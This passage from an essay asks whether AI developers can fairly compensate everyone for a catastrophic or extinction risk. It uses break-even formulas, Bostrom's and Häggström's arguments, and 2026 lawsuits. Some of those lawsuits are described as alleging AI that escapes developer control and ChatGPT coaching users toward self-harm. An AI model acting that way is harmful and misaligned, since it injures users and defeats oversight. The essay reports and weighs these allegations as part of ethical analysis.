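The surveys suggest that willingness to accept a risk doesn't simply rise with the payment offered. In the first one, at least a quarter of the residents would have accepted the repository without payment but refused it with one. If villagers react in the same way, there may be no sum above which they would all agree, and a real firm could not find a figure as precise as the 2 million in the plant case. A firm that sends 6 million without asking might also frighten or insult the people it hopes to satisfy.

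However, both Swiss questions were requests for permission, so we can't learn from them how people respond when a risk is coming anyway. A resident who would vote against a repository that came with compensation might still want the money if the government built it without her agreement. We also can't tell from the percentages whether the residents were right to refuse. Someone has to live near the waste, and it may be fairer to pay those people than to rely on their sense of duty, even if they dislike the offer.

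## What changes when the risk is a catastrophe for everyone?

If the plant explodes, it kills people in one village. Courts, insurers and relatives elsewhere survive and can settle what the firm owes, and the firm can pay the villagers long before anything goes wrong. Advanced AI may pose a different kind of risk. Häggström argues that companies could soon build machines far more capable than people, and that the machines' goals may conflict with human welfare unless somebody finds a way to prevent it. In the worst case, the machines would kill everyone, including the companies' owners, and most of the promised benefits would never arrive.

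### A benefit that depends on surviving

In versions 3 and 4, the village keeps its money whether or not there is an accident. The cures and wealth people hope to get from advanced AI lie mostly in the future, so a person receives her share only if the catastrophe doesn't happen first. Her share therefore has to be larger than if she received it in advance.

Suppose the technology gives her a probability *p* of dying. Let *L* be what she would lose by dying, and *b* what she would gain by surviving with a share of the benefits. Both compare her position with a world in which nobody builds the technology, in whatever units she cares about. She loses *L* with probability *p* and gains *b* with probability 1 − *p*, so she at least breaks even ex ante if

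(1 − *p*)*b* ≥ *pL*, or *b* ≥ *pL*/(1 − *p*).

| Risk of death, *p* | Least benefit, as a share of *L* | The same, for someone with 40 years left |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 10 months |
| 10% | 11% | 4.4 years |
| 20% | 25% | 10 years |
| 50% | 100% | 40 years |
| 90% | 900% | 360 years |

*The last column treats every year of life as equally valuable.*

If she could enjoy the whole benefit beforehand, she would need only *pL*. At a 2% risk this makes almost no difference, but at 50% it halves the amount she needs.

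Rearranging the condition gives the largest risk that a given benefit can make up for, *b*/(*b* + *L*). Suppose money and comfort could add at most half as much to someone's life as she would lose by dying. Then no amount of benefit-sharing could make up for a risk above one in three.

### Aaronson's 2%

According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" in 2023 for the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and put his own at 2%. He reasoned that AI might save us from the many other things that threaten to wipe us out. For Aaronson, then, *b* includes a better chance of staying alive. If other dangers had a 2% chance of killing everyone and successful AI would remove them all, a 2% risk from AI would leave the odds of survival unchanged, and any cures or wealth would be an added benefit.

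Häggström doesn't state his own parameter, but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. Disagreement about the size of the risk matters because someone who believes it is 20% needs about 12 times as much benefit in return as someone who believes it is 2%.

Häggström also warns against applying the 2% to each new model separately. If every release had a 2% chance of killing everyone, the total risk would reach 18% after ten releases and pass 50% after 35. Aaronson's figure was for AI development as a whole, so a single release with a 2% risk would reach that limit by itself. A company could also easily overcount the benefits by citing the same hoped-for cure for cancer to justify each of ten releases.

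For a person with 40 years left to live, a one-in-a-million chance of death reduces life expectancy by about 21 minutes, and a slightly better search engine might be worth that. But Häggström calculates that the same chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that number seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

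In Endörfer's aeroplane example, somebody was almost certain to be injured. Here, the 8,000 expected deaths are an average of two extremes, since almost certainly nobody will die, but there is a very small chance that everybody will. An ex post complaint is therefore very unlikely to arise, and if it does, nobody will be left to make it or answer it.

### Selling the right to compensation for one's own death

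Under Nozick's idea, people could sell their claims in advance and so benefit even from a payment for their own deaths. Suppose the law made the firm pay 10 million for each villager it killed, and one villager had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed. She could sell her claim to another company for up to about 10,000 and spend the money while alive. If the firm killed her, the buyer would collect the 10 million.

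A claim to compensation has value only if someone survives to collect and someone survives to pay. A claim that falls due only when everyone is dead is worthless from the start, so no company would buy it, however large the sum. The prospect of owing that sum also wouldn't give AI developers any reason to be careful beyond their wish to stay alive.

Loans against the benefits people expect if all goes well could not give everyone an early share of wealth that AI has not yet created. Individuals could borrow this way, and lenders could even ignore the risk of extinction, since they would not be alive to need repayment. But each loan only moves existing goods from one person exposed to the risk to another. A payment that reached everyone in time would therefore have to come from wealth that already exists.

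Compensation could also fail after a smaller catastrophe. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued several AI companies, including Anthropic. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites a document for investors in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, survivors would have claims that nobody could pay in full. Like the villagers in version 2, the public is then insuring the companies without receiving a premium.

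### The case for taking the risk

The philosopher Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people alive today stand to gain enough from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to justify a considerable risk. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves dramatically. He thinks superintelligence could bring that improvement.

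His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, the yearly chance of death would be so low that people could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching the AI would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it would kill everyone was below 97%. This is the ex ante condition with an *L* of 40 years and a *b* of 1,360. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

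Most people don't value their thousandth year as much as their next one. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He accounts for this with a formula from health economics that makes each further year worth a little less. In the simple model, this lowers the limit only from 97% to about 93%. But the formula also implies that people would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, and few probably would.

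Häggström makes a similar objection in *Full speed ahead!* He thinks very few ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Someone could answer that these people don't understand how much they stand to gain, but Häggström considers it paternalistic to act on that answer. He also objects that the analysis leaves out future generations. A reply in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defends the focus on existing people as a reasonable way to study one component of a more complete moral view. Bostrom also writes that his results don't by themselves support any particular policy.

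If Bostrom is right about the benefits, AI companies resemble the water seller in the desert more than the firm with the plant, because people would still die of old age and disease if the companies walked away. The companies didn't cause those deaths and may be able to prevent many of them. But people can't turn down the risk from AI the way the hiker could turn down the water or a heart patient can turn down surgery. Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks the companies should at least have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

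As in the hiker's case, the verdict also depends on the baseline. People might gain from a risky launch compared with no superintelligence and still lose compared with a safer launch. Suppose launching today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and waiting two years would cut this to 10%. On Bostrom's other assumptions, an average person's life expectancy is 40 years if nobody ever launches, 1,120 if a company launches now, and about 1,200 if it waits. A company that launches now to beat its rivals therefore gives this person over 1,000 more expected years than if nobody launched, but about 80 fewer than if it had waited. The advantage it gains at the expense of those 80 years looks much more like an exploiter's gain than anything in the choice between AI and no AI.

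Bostrom himself often favours this sort of delay. In many of his models, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers can make it safer faster once they have the actual system to study. He warns that a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by driving the work into secret military programmes. A company that could safely wait can't use that warning as an excuse, but one whose less careful rivals would go ahead anyway has a better defence.

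### People who want different things

The two-year delay benefits the average person but not everyone. Someone with eight years left has about a 22% chance of dying during the wait, which on the same assumptions cuts her life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 980. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict in this way. Other things equal, people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and should want an earlier launch.

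The next table shows the largest risk that different people could accept without lowering their life expectancy.

| Years left without advanced AI | If success adds 1 year | If success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.6% | 25% |
| 40 | 2.4% | 33% |
| 8 | 11% | 71% |

No single level of risk suits all these people, and the table still leaves out their beliefs and values. Someone who thinks a normal lifespan is enough may see little benefit in centuries of extra life. If she wants nothing else from the technology, her *b* is zero and any risk leaves her worse off.

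In the plant case, the firm could deal with some of these differences by paying more to the people by the fence, and the couple with the newborn could move away. But nobody can move away from a danger to the whole planet. People who never use AI bear the same risk as its most enthusiastic customers, so developers can't limit the danger to those who accept the terms. Since some people would refuse any sum, no payment could fully compensate everyone.

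One defence of imposing the risk is that the world's poorest people would come out ahead, since even a small payment could transform their lives. Bostrom argues that giving priority to those who are worse off strengthens the case for moving quickly. This argument is serious, particularly for people dying of diseases that AI might cure, but theories of exploitation give us a reason to be careful with it. If a woman would accept a 10% risk of death for clean water and basic medicine, her price is low because she lacks things that she may already have a right to. On Steiner's theory, an exchange is exploitative when an earlier injustice has caused the low price. Her need is a reason to help her, but it doesn't make it fairer to impose the risk on her.

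### When developers are in danger too

A plant owner might live a safe distance from the village, but a catastrophe that kills everyone would also kill the developers of the AI that caused it. This seems to weaken the charge that they are taking advantage of other people. Because they share the danger, they have an obvious reason to be careful. Their exposure is also some evidence that they sincerely think the risk is worth taking, which matters on Ferguson's account because whether someone exploits others depends partly on what that person believes.

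But the taxi driver would also have been in the car. If he had jumped the gap without asking, sharing the danger would have shown that he wasn't indifferent to it, but the passengers could still have complained. Knutsson considers it much less problematic to take a risk oneself than to impose it on others. He finds it especially objectionable when someone who stands to benefit risks other people's lives without giving them a say. The developers are the only people who choose to be exposed.

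People can face the same danger on unequal terms. Suppose a catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening, and each person would lose 100 units by dying. If all goes well, a developer gains 40 units and an ordinary person gains 10.

| | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.8 × 40 = 32 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | +12 |
| Ordinary person | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | −12 |

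The developer can sincerely think this is a good bet, even though it is a bad one for almost everyone else. Bostrom mentions profit, influence and glory as reasons some people might want AI sooner than others do. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take greater gambles with AI than is rational for humanity as a whole. Sharing the danger may therefore do little to make developers cautious.

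Developers can also enjoy much of their gain before any catastrophe. Salaries, shares and fame come while the technology is still being developed, whereas a cure for ageing would come only at the end, if at all, and everyone else would have to survive until then to benefit. The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Whatever he meant, the remark describes owners profiting before a catastrophe.

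Because several companies are developing advanced AI at once, each has a further defence. Suppose five companies are racing, and the risk would still be 20% if any one of them dropped out. Each could then say that it makes nobody worse off, so the full compensation it owes is zero. Yet if all five stopped, the risk would disappear. The defence fails because it would also let five firms poison a river without paying compensation, as long as any four of them would have poisoned it anyway. It makes more sense to compare people's position with what it would be if none of the companies had gone ahead, and then divide the cost of compensating them among the companies.

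Because developers share the danger, they differ from an owner who cares nothing for the village. But people can still complain that the developers keep most of the gains from a risk that everyone bears. That complaint would be much weaker if the developers shared the gains as widely as the danger.

### A share that people already have a claim to

Suppose, then, that AI companies did share their gains with everyone. They might regard this as payment for the risk, but perhaps they owed it anyway. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, and none of their five main arguments mentions risk:

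- Human rights include a right to essential goods, which technology may be the best way to provide.
- Developers can do an enormous amount of good at a relatively small cost to themselves.
- It is unfair that people's prospects depend so heavily on where they were born.
- New inventions rely on knowledge that people all over the world have built up over centuries.
- Technology companies profit from a global economy whose rules are unjust.

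Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list the imposition of risk as a further possible ground but don't develop it. They accept that inventors may deserve more than other people, but not that inventors may keep all the benefits.

If they are right, a company that shares its gains may only be paying a debt. An employer who owes a worker $1,000 in wages can't hand over the $1,000 and then claim to have bought her car with it. Similarly, a company can't give people a share they already had a claim to and count it as payment for endangering them.

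Suppose the risk is again 20% and *L* is 100, so a person breaks even if she receives 25 when all goes well. Suppose she also has a claim to 15 from any such technology, even a perfectly safe one. If the company pays her 25, only 10 can count as payment for the risk. The company would have to pay her 43.75 to leave her as well off as she would be with safe technology and her rightful 15, since 0.8 × 43.75 − 0.2 × 100 = 15.

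The company has a good reply, which is that perhaps nobody knows how to build AI safely. In that case, without the risk there would be no AI and no share for her to claim, so she should compare her position with a world without AI. 25 is enough to make her no worse off than she would be in that world. How much she gains depends on what she receives, whether or not the company already owed it to her.

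This reply works best for claims that exist only because someone built the technology. If people deserve a return because their knowledge went into AI, they are owed nothing until an AI uses it. The reply works less well for claims based on human rights and global injustice, which people have already. A mother whose child needs medicine has a right to it whether or not anyone builds AI. If an AI company provides the medicine, she is better off than before, but she has only received what she was already entitled to. The company could object that her government owed her the medicine. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that when governments fail, responsibility can pass to whoever is able to help, and that could include a company grown rich from AI.

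A bolder reply is that if the benefits of AI belong to everyone, the risks do too. Partners who own a fishing boat share both the catch and the chance of losing the boat. On this view, the public is a partner in AI development, and danger is part of the venture. But partners normally help decide whether the boat goes out in a storm. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh keep the claim to benefit separate from any right to a say in governing the technology, though they think such a right probably exists too. A company that calls the public its partner would struggle to explain why it never asked the public about the risk.

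So the company can count the whole 25 when it argues that people's prospects are no worse, but it can't count money it already owed as a generous share of the surplus, just as the employer can't call unpaid wages a gift.

### What companies and governments have offered

The best-known plan for sharing the gains is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. An AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe a related idea, the Windfall Trust, which would direct a percentage of the returns from advanced AI to a trust for all living people. They also report that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global fund for AI. They discuss these ideas as ways of spreading the benefits of AI, not as payment for the risk.

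The news site ArcaMax reported in 2026 that OpenAI was investing $1 billion a year in Alzheimer's research, child safety measures for ChatGPT and other causes. The announcement followed a change in OpenAI's legal structure, and ArcaMax doesn't describe the money as compensation for danger. Divided among eight billion people, it would come to about 12 cents each per year. That is a crude measure, since a treatment for Alzheimer's could be worth far more than it cost. But a treatment would mainly benefit people who develop the disease and live long enough to receive it, while the risk from AI falls on everyone.

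A payment for risk should increase if the danger does. Contributions under the Windfall Clause depend on a company's profits, so a safe company and a reckless one with the same profits would pay the same amount. The clause would divide the gains more fairly, but it wouldn't give either company a financial reason to be more careful.

Timing is another difficulty, because a share of future profits arrives only if people survive, so it has to meet the condition for *b*. Spending on research now is partly an advance payment, but its results may still take years. Companies could put more of today's wealth into benefits that people can use immediately, such as medicine and clean water. This would be fairer to those who may not live to see the later benefits, though it still wouldn't give anyone a chance to refuse.

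### Asking a court to stop the companies

In November 2026, four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want the court to stop what the companies are doing rather than set a price for it. According to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), they want the companies forbidden to develop or use any AI more capable than their best systems on the day of the filing.

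The plaintiffs rely on a California law against unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the plaintiffs call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing superintelligence or AI that matches human intelligence, and releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to the public's health and enjoyment, and cite past incidents and possible future harm.

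"Unfair" here describes the companies' business practices, not how they divide their gains with the public. The plaintiffs allege that the companies endanger everyone with systems they can't control, and they summarize their position as "Defendants must be stopped." This is much closer to accusing the companies of harming or wronging the public than of exploiting it. The plaintiffs don't need a theory of exploitation, because if the risk is as unacceptable as they believe, the companies should not take it on any terms.

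Claims Journal reports that eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values. The penalties would punish OpenAI's conduct, but paying them wouldn't buy it permission to create a risk of catastrophe. The order would make safety a condition of developing the AI, much as villagers with the power to refuse might insist on thicker tanks.

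In *Boomer*, the court let the cement company keep running its plant once it paid its neighbours for the permanent damage. A court couldn't use the same solution for a risk of extinction, because it would have to put a price on the lives of everyone on Earth, including people who would refuse any sum, and make the companies creating the risk pay before the harm occurred.
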